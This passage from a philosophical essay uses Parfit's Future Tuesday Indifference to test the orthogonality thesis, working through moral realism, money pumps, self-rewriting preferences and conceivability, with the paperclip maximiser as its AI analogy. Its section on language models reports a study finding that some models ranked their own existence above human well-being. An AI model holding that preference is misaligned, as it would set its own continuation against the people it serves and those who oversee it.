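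Chappell answered him in the comments. He accepts that the man's attitude is objectively crazy, and so agrees with step 1, but he doubts that intelligence would reveal the truth. He says intelligence corresponds roughly to procedural rationality, while responding correctly to reasons is more like wisdom. False claims about what is possible may turn out to be incoherent, in which case a good enough reasoner could discover that they are false, but false moral views don't seem incoherent.

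Chappell pictures all possible sets of beliefs as a spider web with no single centre. The web has many clusters, each a set of beliefs that is as coherent and defensible as it could be. Everyone starts somewhere on the web, and reasoning moves them towards greater coherence and so towards some cluster. A neutral observer couldn't tell the true cluster from the coherent but false ones, so reasoning well from an arbitrary starting point will probably lead somewhere false. He thinks we may be on the right track about agony, but because of where we started rather than because we are clever.

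Geometry gives some idea of how this could happen. Euclid's geometry and the curved geometries of the nineteenth century are, as far as anyone knows, all consistent, so a brilliant reasoner could go on proving theorems from one set of axioms without reaching a contradiction that forced her to adopt another. Physicists had to make observations to find out which kind of geometry describes physical space, but no observation would show the man whether Tuesday's pain matters.

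Bentham's Bulldog rejects this account of reasoning. He thinks reasoning also lets us grasp deep truths, and that someone who didn't at first find the Tuesday man irrational could come to see through reflection that he is. Something like this must happen in mathematics too, if we know any axioms to be true, since we can't derive all of them from others. But Chappell points out that plenty of smart philosophers hold badly mistaken views about value. He suspects that intelligence may be necessary for such insights but isn't enough. Almost everyone who has thought hard about the Tuesday man already cared about their own Tuesdays, so their agreement is weak evidence of what someone with his starting point would come to see.

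The man is nevertheless a good candidate for reform, even on Chappell's account. He already hates pain six days a week, and he can remember on Wednesday that he hated it on Tuesday too. If reasoning makes people more coherent, it may well lead him to treat all days alike, although, as Chappell has said elsewhere, he could also do that by becoming indifferent to all future agony. The paperclip maximiser does not care about pain on any day, so it would need a wholly new concern to start pursuing pleasure. Bentham's Bulldog therefore moves too quickly from the man to the machine. An intelligent agent might remove an arbitrary exception from what it cares about and still care only about paperclips.

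Häggström describes this middle position mathematically, crediting the idea to Armstrong. As an agent revises its goal, it traces a path through the space of possible goals, and we can ask where such paths end. If the orthogonality thesis holds, nearly any goal could be a stopping place. On the Moral Realism Tall Order, the only stopping place is the goal that morality prescribes. But the number could be somewhere in between, in which case people designing an AI would want to start it near a good stopping place. Indifference to future Tuesdays might not be a stopping place even if maximising paperclips is.

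Mooney rejects moral realism but thinks intelligence could still improve a person's values. He says that people who get better at imagining life in slavery become less likely to support it, because human beings are built so that learning certain facts puts pressure on their values. A human with Parfit's preference might lose it this way if he imagined Tuesday's agony vividly enough on Monday. But Mooney adds that intelligence may matter less for more basic moral questions. Nobody needs to be brilliant to understand what is bad about turning people into paperclips, and the man with Parfit's preference already understands how much Tuesday will hurt.

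### Whether seeing it would move him

Even if the man came to believe on Monday that he had a decisive reason to book Wednesday, Parfit would not have expected that belief to be enough to make him do it. Mackie doubted that there could be facts about reasons that nobody could recognise without being moved to act. When Cogito asked Parfit about this doubt, he said that beliefs about reasons do not necessarily motivate.

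Cogito asked him how such a belief could lead to action. Parfit answered that externalists like him can say that most of us have a standing desire to do what we believe we have reason to do, and that the belief and the desire together lead us to act. He recalled that the philosopher W. D. Ross had similarly said that most people have some desire to do their duty, but that we could know something was our duty even if we had no such desire.

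On this account, the man will switch to Wednesday if he has the standing desire, but a man without it could hold the same belief and still book Tuesday. Whether a machine would switch depends on whether its designers or its training gave it such a desire. A realist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis without using any of Bostrom's three ways of defending it against beliefs that motivate by themselves, even if she grants that every superintelligent machine would know the truth about Tuesdays.

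Michael Smith connects the belief and the motive more tightly. In his view, someone who judges that she has a reason to do something will be moved to do it unless she is practically irrational, as in weakness of will. For Smith, judging that she has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony means judging that she would want to avoid it if she were fully informed and her desires were coherent. If she believes this and still doesn't want to avoid the agony, her attitudes don't fit together. The failure is then procedural, and a more coherent agent would be less prone to it.

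Parfit and Smith disagree less than they seem to. Both can accept Korsgaard's example of the depressed woman, though Smith would add that her depression has made her irrational. So both allow that an agent can know and not care. Smith's view helps Bentham's Bulldog only if great intelligence brings the kind of coherence Smith has in mind, but excellent forecasters and planners are often weak-willed about their own lives. Bentham's Bulldog says that most humans are weak-willed but that fully rational AIs would not be. That is true by definition, since a weak-willed agent isn't fully rational, so it doesn't tell us whether the most capable AIs will be fully rational.

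He considers the objection that some very smart people are psychopaths, and answers that all smart people care about their own suffering. But people who aren't smart also care about their own suffering, and so do cats. Since this concern is just as common without intelligence, finding it in intelligent people isn't evidence that intelligence produces it.

He also answers Bostrom's suggestion that a strong enough standing desire could override whatever a belief motivates an agent to do. He says developers can't simply install a desire of that strength, because they train values into modern systems instead of writing them in directly. He also says that someone with a powerful urge to make paperclips would realise, once he had experienced pleasure, that it was more worth bringing about than paperclips. Parfit's man fits this second claim poorly, because he has been in pain on a great many Tuesdays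 and has wanted it to stop each time, yet Parfit supposes that he is still indifferent to pain on the next one.

The evidence from ordinary people is mixed. Parfit told Cogito that reflection might change our attitudes, or it might change only our beliefs about whether they are justified, leaving us "lumbered" with them. He mentioned Buddhist monks, who meditate to fully absorb the truth of a doctrine about the self that they find very hard to believe. He also said that he sometimes wanted to kick his car, even though he knew his anger was irrational. But he thought that refusing to endorse such reactions helps people overcome them. A man who thought his indifference to Tuesdays was like this anger might find that it faded over the years, or he might go on scheduling his pain for Tuesdays and feel foolish about it.

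Müller and Cannon raise a different worry, that an AI which saw that its goals were morally wrong but wasn't moved to change them might lack motivation altogether. They ask whether such a system could be superintelligent or dangerous. But an agent can lack one motive and have others. If the man believed that he should choose Wednesday but wasn't moved by that belief, he would still want to avoid Wednesday's pain, and that would be enough to make him book Tuesday.

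### Evidence from language models

In support of step 2, Bentham's Bulldog cites GPT-4, which he says can talk about morality as coherently as it talks about other things. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) have since tested whether the values of language models converge as the models improve. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. Larger models chose more decisively and more consistently. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest. The models' preferences also grew more alike as their scores on a test of general knowledge rose. But some models put their own existence above human well-being, so a model can evidently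 become coherent without becoming moral.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether more capable models get closer to human values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' and people's answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Making a model ten times larger reduced its distance from human preferences by only about 21%. At that rate, a model a hundred times larger would still be about 62% as far away. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. He gave models a survey based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements rest on several distinct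 foundations. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew with capability.

These tests record how models answer questions. A model might state a norm or choose the humane option, then ignore the norm while carrying out a task, so the results have little bearing on step 3. They bear only slightly on step 2, because language models learn from human writing and developers then train them on human judgements. A model that calls the Tuesday man irrational could have learned that view from the many people who hold it. A better test would use a capable system that began with his indifference, had no human opinions to copy, and was left to think about it.

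## Whether the preference makes an agent less capable

Someone can be good at getting the strange things he wants and still be a poor planner if he spends one day undoing what he did the day before. The tensed man, who doesn't care what happens to him on a Tuesday until that Tuesday arrives, seems to have this fault, and simple arithmetic shows how much he could lose by it.

Suppose a man with Future Tuesday Indifference needs an operation that will cause him 100 units of pain on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. A dollar matters to him as much as one unit of pain, and he never spends money on Tuesdays, so he always minds losing it. He is booked for Wednesday.

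1. On Monday he counts the Wednesday operation as a cost of 10 and the Tuesday one as a cost of 0. He would pay anything up to $10 to switch, and the clerk charges him $5.
2. On Tuesday morning the 100 units are about to happen to him, and he now cares about them as anyone would. Moving back to Wednesday would spare him 90 units on balance. The clerk charges $50 and he pays it gladly.
3. On Wednesday he has the operation he had booked in the first place, and he is $55 poorer.

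Whichever day we ask him, he will agree that this is worse than leaving the booking alone. His total cost is 65, when it could have been 10. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. In the standard example, given in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A dealer can trade him round the circle until he pays to get back what he started with. The tensed man's preferences don't run in a circle on any one day, but he ranks Tuesday's operation above Wednesday's on Monday and below it on Tuesday morning.

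### If he sees it coming

The clerk's scheme depends on the man not considering on Monday what he will do on Tuesday. A good planner in Bostrom's sense would realise that a Tuesday booking he can cancel will end in a Wednesday operation and a loss of $55, so he would refuse Monday's trade.

He can do better still if the clerk will sell him, for $8, a Tuesday booking that nobody can cancel.

| What he does | Cost by Monday's standard | Cost by Tuesday morning's standard |
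|---|---|---|
| Keeps the Wednesday booking | 10 | 10 |
| Pays $5 to switch, then $50 to switch back | 65 | 65 |
| Pays $8 for a Tuesday booking he can't cancel | 8 | 108 |

On Monday he buys the booking he can't cancel. On Tuesday he suffers all 100 units and begs to get out of it, as he foresaw. But by the standard he used when he chose, he is $2 ahead and everything has gone as planned. A critic can say he has lost only by counting the 100 units, which he didn't count on Monday. She may still think that he has overlooked a reason, or that his Monday self has treated his Tuesday self appallingly, but neither would be a mistake in how he pursued what he wanted.

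Foreseeing the trades doesn't always protect him, though. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, notes that some people whose preferences shift with time would accept a ruinous pair of offers even if they knew about both in advance. A dealer could do this to the tensed man with two independent offers. Suppose he must have a procedure on Tuesday that will cause him 100 units of pain. On Monday the clinic offers him $5 to accept a cheaper anaesthetic, which will add 50 units. On Tuesday, whatever he did on Monday, it offers him a $40 drug that will remove 50 units.

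| | Buys the drug on Tuesday | Doesn't buy the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 on Monday | 100 units of pain, $35 down | 150 units of pain, $5 up |
| Refuses the $5 | 50 units of pain, $40 down | 100 units of pain, no change in money |

On Monday he considers only the money, and taking the clinic's offer leaves him $5 better off whether or not he buys the drug. On Tuesday the drug spares him 50 units of pain for $40, which is a good buy whatever he did on Monday. He therefore accepts both offers and ends up with the original 100 units of pain and $35 less. If he had refused both, he would have had the same pain and kept his money. Working this out on Monday doesn't help, because he would still buy the drug on Tuesday, and refusing the $5 would only leave him $40 down instead of $35. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the man on Monday and the same man on Tuesday, in which each does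 what is best for himself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had refused.

Circular preferences give similar results. According to *Money Pump with Foresight*, an agent can stop the usual money pump by reasoning backwards from the last offer, but not a pump run by an exploiter who persists. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that reasoning backwards implausibly assumes the agent would still trust her own future rationality at a point she could have reached only by acting irrationally. The clinic example doesn't depend on that assumption, because the man doesn't have to predict anything to see that each of the two offers is worth taking.

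He needs some control over his later choices, though his forecasts are perfect with or without it. If on Monday he could sign away his right to buy the drug, he would take the $5 and bear 150 units of pain, and on Monday he would consider that a success.

### Rewriting his own preferences

Signing one contract after another would be a nuisance. Suppose instead that he could edit his own preferences, as a program might, and let the edited version make all his later choices. What would he change?

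On Monday the man wants to minimise the total of all his future expenses and all his future pain, except pain on Tuesdays. A successor who tries to minimise exactly that total will do at least as well by it as an equally skilled successor who tries to minimise anything else. This successor gives Tuesday's pain no weight on Monday or on Tuesday morning, so he never pays to switch back. The man therefore gains, by his own Monday standard, if he turns himself into the tenseless man, who ignores pain on every later Tuesday even while it is happening.

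Suppose the man chooses between 100 units of pain on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday every week for ten weeks, and can always cancel a Tuesday booking for $50. By Monday's standard, the tenseless successor's total loss is 0. An ordinary hedonist, who counts pain equally on every day, chooses Wednesday each time and loses 100. If the man leaves himself as he is, he loses 100 if he foresees his changes of mind and 600 if he keeps choosing Tuesday and then paying to cancel.

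By Häggström's reasoning, even agony on a Tuesday won't give an agent with Future Tuesday Indifference a motive to care about later Tuesdays, because doing so wouldn't relieve its present pain. The best change it could make to its preferences that day would be to keep minding the pain until midnight and then never mind pain on a Tuesday again. It would turn itself into an ordinary hedonist at that point only if it followed a decision theory that recommends making an improvement even when it can no longer help.

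So becoming an ordinary hedonist is not the best change by his own standard on any day, but it can still be better than no change. Suppose he has to have a procedure that will cause 100 units of pain on whichever Tuesday he has it, and every Tuesday he can pay $50 to put it off for another week. On Monday he wants to have it the next day, because he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. But on Tuesday he will be tempted to pay, and the Tuesday after that he will be tempted again. A hedonist would see that the $50 buys only a delay, and would have the procedure on the first Tuesday. If the man can't make himself tenseless, then on Monday he may prefer becoming a hedonist to staying as he is.

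Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals, but he lists some cases where they might not. For instance, an agent may change a goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or discard part of a goal if storing it takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. The second reason might lead a man who expected hardly any pain for the rest of his life to drop his exception for Tuesdays and so become a hedonist, though the exception is so short that storing it would take almost no resources.

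Danaher suspected that a very skilled planner couldn't sustain the indifference. He was partly right, because a skilled planner who could rewrite himself wouldn't go on for long ignoring future Tuesdays but caring about each one when it arrived. But he would resolve the conflict by becoming indifferent to the present Tuesday too, whereas Bentham's Bulldog expects a very intelligent agent to start caring about every day.

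The change might still spare him Tuesday's agony. On Parfit's account, pain is bad because one dislikes being in that state, and the edit may remove the dislike. The man would then have saved himself from agony without ever having cared about it. If the edit removed only his willingness to act on the dislike, he would hate every minute of the pain and still turn down the clerk's offer to reschedule.

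### A fixed total

Write *p* for the pain the tenseless man feels on a given day and *m* for what he spends that day. He wants to minimise

C = the sum of *p* over every day that is not a Tuesday + the sum of *m* over every day.

Money he pays out on a Tuesday counts because it leaves him less to spend on other days.

He uses the same C every day. When the clerk offers to move his operation to Tuesday for $5, C falls from 10 to 5 and he accepts. On Tuesday morning she offers to move it back for $50, which would raise C from 5 to 65, and he refuses. Given the clinic's two offers, he takes the $5 on Monday and doesn't buy the drug.

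No series of trades can return him to his original booking with less money. He accepts a trade only if it lowers C, and having the same booking with less money would mean a higher C.

The proof would work just as well if the tenseless man ignored pain on his aunt's birthdays, or counted pain on Thursdays seven times over, provided that he always used the same weights. Parfit objected that the man draws an arbitrary line. The tenseless man draws the same line as the tensed one, but nobody can money-pump him. The tensed man loses his $55 because the weight he gives to Tuesday's pain jumps from 0 to 1 at midnight.

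Ahmed says more generally that someone who prefers good things sooner avoids exploitation if the relative value she puts on two dates stays the same as the dates approach. He describes someone who, on day 0, values a good 33% less if it comes on day 2 instead of day 1, but only 10% less if it comes on day 9 instead of day 8. If she stayed equally patient, then by day 7 she would take off 33% for the wait from day 8 to day 9, and a dealer could profit from the change. Instead, she grows more patient with age, at just the rate needed to keep the figure at 10%. In effect she has given each date a permanent weight, as the tenseless man has done with weekdays.

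Ahmed is unimpressed by this solution. He asks why the time she has already lived should affect how much she now cares about her future. But he grants that nobody could exploit her, so he is objecting to what her concern depends on, much as Parfit does with the Tuesday man.

Some people who write about advanced AI expect exploitation to force such systems to have coherent preferences. EJT sets out the usual argument in a post on the Alignment Forum. Theorems are supposed to show that unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards than others it could have chosen. The argument's other premise is that sufficiently advanced agents won't choose such strategies, so we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility. Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't rule out the tenseless man's preference,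 because he maximises utility by keeping C as low as he can.

### Ordinary impatience

Most people have a milder form of the tensed man's trouble. In Parfit's example, he decides to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes, because a moment's agony is better than the long discomfort of easing it off hair by hair. When the moment comes, he changes his mind. He explains that we discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. In March, someone may prefer a large reward in June to a smaller one in May, but by the end of April prefer the smaller one because it is nearly here.

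Ahmed shows how a dealer could exploit this with the example of Alice, using figures he admits are unrealistically dramatic. For Alice, a good thing loses 80% of its value if it comes in two days instead of tomorrow, but only 20% if it comes in three days instead of two. She expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she gladly gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday, which leaves her with 40 and 90. By Tuesday she has become impatient for Wednesday, and she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day, 10 fewer than she started with.

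Foresight doesn't help her if the dealer will make Tuesday's offer whatever she does on Monday. If she refuses on Monday and accepts on Tuesday, she will get 70 and 20, which by Monday's standard is worth 86 of Wednesday's units. If she accepts both offers, she will get 50 and 50, which is worth 90, so on Monday she does better to accept.

Impatience alone doesn't make an agent exploitable. A man who cares exactly half as much about each day as about the day before will always want at least two units on Thursday in exchange for one on Wednesday, whether he is asked on Sunday or on Tuesday, so a dealer can't profit by selling him a trade on one day and its reversal on the other.

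Having a respectable reason for discounting can even make an agent easier to exploit. Parfit once suggested that it may be rational to care less about one's distant future because one has fewer psychological connections to it, such as memories and character traits. Ahmed's main argument is that anyone who discounted this way would be open to exploitation. Suppose that Alice loses half of her memories and a fifth of her character traits each day, again an absurdly fast rate, and that she gives the two groups equal weight at first. She will keep about 68% of her remaining connections over the day that starts tomorrow, and about 72% over the following day, because by then most of her memories, which fade faster, will have gone. If she discounts by the same rule each day, her preferences between two dates will shift as the dates approach. A dealer can therefore exploit her even though she has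 a reason for caring less about later days, but can't exploit the tenseless man, who has no reason for ignoring Tuesdays.

People do revise their plans in this way. *Four days later in Cincinnati* describes how the writer William Burroughs tried to give up heroin by planning a series of progressively smaller shots. Each time a shot came due, he took more than he had planned, which left less for the later ones. The economist Robert Strotz asked in 1955 whether someone who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it. Strack and Taubinsky explain that his work led to the intuition that people who don't discount at a constant rate will often revise their plans. Ahmed gives the everyday example of people who buy a year's gym membership and then rarely go, though he adds that they may simply have been too optimistic about themselves.

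Not everyone who takes the smaller, sooner reward is impatient in this sense. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, discusses the Stanford experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait fifteen minutes for two. Later work suggested that many who didn't wait came from poor homes and doubted that the second marshmallow would come.

Many people with this weakness are very capable, and they manage it by setting deadlines and keeping cigarettes out of the house. If the tensed man is less capable because his preferences shift, so are most of us, to a smaller degree.

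### Wanting pain to be over

Parfit's hospital patient would rather have had ten hours of surgery yesterday than have one hour to come today. Beforehand he would have chosen the shorter operation, so his preference can reverse as time passes. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, found a way to exploit this if the patient also dislikes risk, even though nobody can alter the earlier operation by the time he changes his mind.

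On Monday the patient learns that she will have one of two courses of surgery, each equally likely. The early course involves four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course involves three painful hours on Thursday. After any operation she will have amnesia for several days, so on Wednesday she won't know whether she had surgery on Tuesday.

| | Effect if she has the early course | Effect if she has the late course |
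|---|---|---|
| Pill offered on Monday | 29 minutes less pain on Thursday | 31 minutes more |
| Pill offered on Wednesday | 30 minutes more | 30 minutes less |
| Both pills | 1 minute more | 1 minute more |

On Monday the early course is the worse prospect, with five hours of pain against three. Monday's pill makes the early course better and the late course worse, which narrows the gap by an hour. It also adds one minute to the pain she can expect on average, which Dougherty supposes she will accept to reduce her risk. By Wednesday she no longer minds about Tuesday's four hours, so the late course is the worse prospect, with three hours still to come against one. Wednesday's pill narrows that gap without adding to the pain she can expect on average, so she takes it too. She is then certain to have one more minute of pain than if she had refused both pills. As with the clinic's two offers,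 each pill is worth taking whether or not she takes the other.

Dougherty finds this troubling because disliking risk and wanting pain to be over both seem perfectly rational. He doesn't claim to know which assumption to give up. We might deny that it is irrational to be vulnerable to such a money pump, or decide that one of the two attitudes is irrational, or that only the combination is. The tensed man is less of a puzzle, because a dealer can exploit him even if he doesn't dislike risk, and few people start out thinking that his attitude is rational.

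Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, considers how people trade experiences for other goods when no risk is involved. His character Victoria cares about past pleasure only a fifth as much as future pleasure. She eats at a restaurant whose owners ask guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Before the meal, she thinks its fifty minutes of pleasure are worth $50, but afterwards she leaves only $10. Dougherty argues that this is irrational. He accepts that people's preferences can change, but thinks that someone who will have to live with her spending at every later age needs a settled view of what an experience is worth.

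On Monday, the tensed man would pay nothing to avoid a unit of Tuesday's pain, but on Tuesday morning he would pay up to a dollar. The tenseless man is consistent, because he would pay nothing on any day of his life. Dougherty would still object, because he thinks the price should depend only on the experience itself, and pain on a Tuesday is no milder than pain on other days. That demand goes beyond consistency and is close to Parfit's.

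Some changes over time do no harm. In *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), Chappell discusses Parfit's example of the excitement we feel when the lights go down in a theatre. Nobody later regrets being more excited then than a week before, but people do regret choosing a small pleasure sooner over a greater one later. So a man whose dread of Tuesday grew as it approached would not be harmed by this if he never changed his mind about the booking.

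### Judging one day at a time

All these arguments fault a person for how his choices on different days combine, which some philosophers think is the wrong thing to judge. Brian Hedden's thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), holds that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions, and uses this to rebut arguments that start from how a rational agent will behave over time. On a view like this, the man decided correctly on both Monday and Tuesday, given what he cared about each day, and he never made a separate decision to lose $55 that could be criticised.

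Suppose a woman pays $5 to have the heating in her house turned up, and her husband then pays $50 to have it turned down again. The couple have wasted $55, but neither need be irrational. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni similarly compares a person at two times to separate decision-makers, though mainly because the later self has different evidence. He thinks the two selves mostly share their values, which is less true of the tensed man. DiGiovanni adds that the earlier self can still make commitments that influence the later one, as the man does when he buys the booking that nobody can cancel.

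Dougherty considered this reply in 2011. He agrees that people can change their preferences without being irrational. Someone may expect to be liberal when young and conservative in middle age, but by middle age she no longer endorses her earlier politics. By contrast, a person who wants her pains to be over always endorses the pattern that makes her preferences conflict. Dougherty suggests that such a person ought to act as one agent over time. He concedes that this is less convincing the more we regard a person at different times as different agents.

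The tensed man is more like Dougherty's patient than like the ageing liberal, because he has not changed his outlook and moved on. On Tuesday morning he bitterly regrets the booking he made on Monday, but he would still happily book something just as bad for next Tuesday. Dougherty's reply might not apply to him if he merely found himself with the indifference and didn't endorse it, which Parfit's description of it as a bare fact allows.

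Dougherty also considers the reply that a person who falls into a pump isn't irrational and only lacks the power to bind himself. He warns that this would excuse circular preferences too, since someone who had them but could bind himself would never make the full circle of trades. Most decision theorists would be reluctant to accept that.

Even if Hedden is right, he has answered only the charge of irrationality. Bostrom wanted a notion of intelligence that helps predict what a system will do, and whether we blame Monday's decision, Tuesday's or neither doesn't affect that prediction. A tensed agent that can't bind or rewrite itself will achieve less over a week than a tenseless one with the same forecasts and planning skill, by the standard both use on Monday.

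### Lying to him about the date

The tenseless man can be exploited too, by lies about what day it is. If a swindler persuades him on a Tuesday that it is Wednesday, he will pay $50 to avoid 100 units of pain, and will think he wasted the money when he learns the truth. If the swindler persuades him on a Wednesday that it is Tuesday, he will accept 100 units of pain for $1, which leaves him 99 worse off by his own standard. Neither lie would work on an ordinary hedonist, who cares only about how much the pain will hurt. A lie about how much it will hurt would fool both of them.

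An agent with this preference also has to keep track of what day it is, and his enemies can lie to him about it. A careful planner would check several calendars against each other, which for most purposes would take little effort. A system that had no clock of its own and relied on other people for the date would be much more vulnerable to mistakes and deception.

The date can also change without anyone lying. Samoa skipped a Friday in December 2011, when it moved to the other side of the International Date Line. If a government skipped a Tuesday on which the man had booked an operation, he would need to know whether he ignores the days that people call Tuesday or every seventh day from some fixed starting point. If he ignores the days called Tuesday, whoever controls the calendar can decide which of his pains he minds. A surgeon could also affect this by starting a Tuesday operation so late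 that it runs past midnight, into a day whose pain the man does mind.

His indifference also gives him no motive to resist anyone who wants to hurt him on a Tuesday, because the extra pain doesn't raise C. He might agree to the pain for a cent. Ahmed counts a person as exploited if her own choices lower her well-being at some time without raising it at any other. If the tenseless man really would suffer, someone could exploit him in this sense just by asking him to swap a mild Tuesday operation for an agonising one, though he wouldn't count the swap as a loss.

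Pain is also useful as a warning. A man who felt a burn on Tuesday and didn't mind it might leave his hand on the stove. He does mind how the hand will feel on Wednesday, though, so he will take it away if he thinks that far ahead. Pain makes most of us pull away at once, but on Tuesdays he would have to notice the danger and work out how the burn would affect the rest of his week.

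## Whether such an agent is possible or only describable

The clerk and the swindler can take the man's money only if such a man could exist. Parfit describes him in a single paragraph, and readers who look for a contradiction in it don't find one. Bostrom goes further and treats very intelligent agents with strange goals as logically possible. Three claims are easy to confuse here.

1. We can describe a very intelligent agent with Future Tuesday Indifference without noticing a contradiction.
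2. Nobody would ever find a contradiction in the description, however long and well they thought about it.
3. Such an agent could exist.

In David Chalmers's terms, a situation is prima facie conceivable for someone who has considered it and found nothing wrong with it. It is ideally conceivable if no better reasoning could show that judgment to be mistaken. A student may suppose that some forty-digit number is prime and notice nothing wrong, although a calculation would show that 7,919 divides it. It is prima facie conceivable for her that the number is prime, but not ideally conceivable.

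A story can fail to make sense as a whole even when every part of it does. In one puzzle that Chalmers discusses, a grim reaper will kill a man at one o'clock if he is still alive then. Another reaper will do the same at half past twelve, another at a quarter past, and so on without end, each coming closer to noon. The man can't be alive at any time after noon, because some reaper would already have killed him. But no reaper can kill him either, because he would first have had to survive all the earlier ones. The story contradicts itself, although each reaper makes sense on its own.

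Parfit's story may not show that such an agent is possible. We can imagine great intelligence, and we can imagine someone who is indifferent to agony next Tuesday, but it doesn't follow that one mind could combine them. Chalmers points out that someone who imagines mathematicians announcing a proof has imagined only evidence that the theorem is true. Similarly, a reader who imagines a prize-winning professor who schedules painful operations for Tuesdays may have imagined only the signs of intelligence.

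We can test whether such an agent is possible by filling in the details and seeing whether problems arise. The small program that picks a day for a procedure does this for a very simple case, since anyone can check that it forecasts a pain of 9 and multiplies it by 0. Armstrong's constructions do the same for far more capable systems, though less completely.

Parfit's paragraph isn't enough for Bostrom, who needs the claim that the agent involves no hidden contradiction, though he doesn't need to show that anybody could build it. Chalmers defends a link between ideal conceivability and possibility in the widest sense, but not between conceivability and what the laws of nature allow. For example, we can coherently imagine an object moving at a billion metres per second, more than three times the speed of light. Armstrong therefore asks separately whether agents with strange goals could exist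 in theory and whether people could build them if they could build artificial intelligence at all. He doesn't claim to have proved that people could build them, but argues for the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals.

An agent can have a goal that is impossible to achieve. In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent tries to disprove, within classical logic, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B", though it is bound to fail. So to refute Bostrom, a critic has to show that it is contradictory for an intelligent agent to have the goal. Besides arguing that an intelligent agent would see its error, the critic could argue that the contradiction lies in wanting such a thing at all, or in foreseeing agony and not minding.

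### Saucers of mud and silent radios

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what we would make of a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. We would ask what he wants it for. If he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it, we would look for something about the mud that attracts him. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or he would like to have something of his own. If he rejects every such suggestion, Anscombe thinks we no longer understand what he means by "want".

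The Tuesday man does better than this, because he can say what is good about the Tuesday booking. It spares him Wednesday's pain, which everybody understands. He is odd because he lacks a concern, and we don't usually expect people to tell us what is attractive about not caring. The paperclip maximiser is much more like the man with the mud, since it wants paperclips and can't say anything good about them.

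In the 1990s, Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on any radio that he sees is off. The man is simply disposed to do this, and isn't trying to hear music or the news or to escape the silence. Quinn argued that this disposition gives him no reason to turn on a radio. Someone who thinks that desires give us reasons must therefore mean more by "desire" than a tendency to act. Quinn's argument depends on such a man being possible.

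Anscombe's and Quinn's arguments are a difficulty for a Humean who wants to say that the paperclip maximiser has good reason to make paperclips, but much less of one for Bostrom, who wants to predict behaviour. Armstrong's test looks only at the outcomes an agent reaches, so by that test Quinn's man has the goal of turning on radios. A superintelligent machine with the same disposition would be a serious problem even if we decided that it didn't, strictly speaking, want anything.

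### What would show that he has the preference

Donald Davidson offered a more general argument for limits on what anyone can want. He held that we can work out what a person believes, wants and means only by working out all three together, and only by assuming that the person is mostly consistent and mostly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, Lewis built on this approach in his account of how thoughts get their content. On such accounts, a person's desires are the ones that the best interpretation of their behaviour includes. If the best interpretation of a person never included Future Tuesday Indifference, nobody could have it, even though we can describe it.

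In 1983 David Lewis showed that an interpreter needs more than a good fit with behaviour to work out what someone believes and wants. Suppose a man will never learn anything about the far side of the Moon. Two possible worlds are alike in everything he will ever observe or do, but in one of them somebody on the far side is in agony. An interpreter assigns the man a degree of belief in each world and a value for each. If she swaps both the degrees of belief and the values between the two worlds, her account still predicts the same behaviour. She can do this with any number of such worlds, until she has credited an ordinary man with a strong desire for horrors he will never observe, and his behaviour will never show that she is wrong.

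Lewis concluded that interpreters must also be charitable, crediting people with attitudes that are reasonable given the lives they have lived. They should also prefer content that picks out natural categories over content full of arbitrary exceptions. His example is close to Parfit's. We should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case wanting to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis thought that favouring natural content is part of what it is for a state to have content at all, so he was not making a generalisation about human psychology that an odd enough person might refute.

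This doesn't rule out the Tuesday man, because evidence can override the presumption. Lewis discusses an invented operation called quaddition, which gives the same answers as addition for small numbers and gives 5 whenever a number is too large. A pupil who does sums in the ordinary way is adding, even if he has never met a number large enough for the two operations to give different answers. But someone could explicitly decide to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow, and then he would be quadding. The odd intention needs something positive in its favour, whereas addition "can win by default".

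The man's bookings alone don't show that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He may book the agonising Tuesday operation because he expects it not to hurt, because he thinks Tuesday is a lucky day, because he wants to suffer, or because he counts on a weekly spell of detachment that will stop him minding. Each of these explanations has other implications for his behaviour, which we can test by offering him further choices.

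- **A bet on his own pain.** On Monday we ask him to guess how he will rate the pain while he is in it, and promise him money on Friday if he is right. A man who thinks that Tuesday operations don't hurt will guess low. The indifferent man guesses high, keeps his booking and collects the money.
- **Two painless operations, one on Tuesday and one on Wednesday.** A man who thinks Tuesday is lucky will choose Tuesday, while the indifferent man doesn't mind which he has.
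- **A mild operation and an agonising one, both next Tuesday.** Someone who wants to suffer, or to do penance, will pay extra for the agony. The indifferent man will take either, and a cent is enough to sway him.
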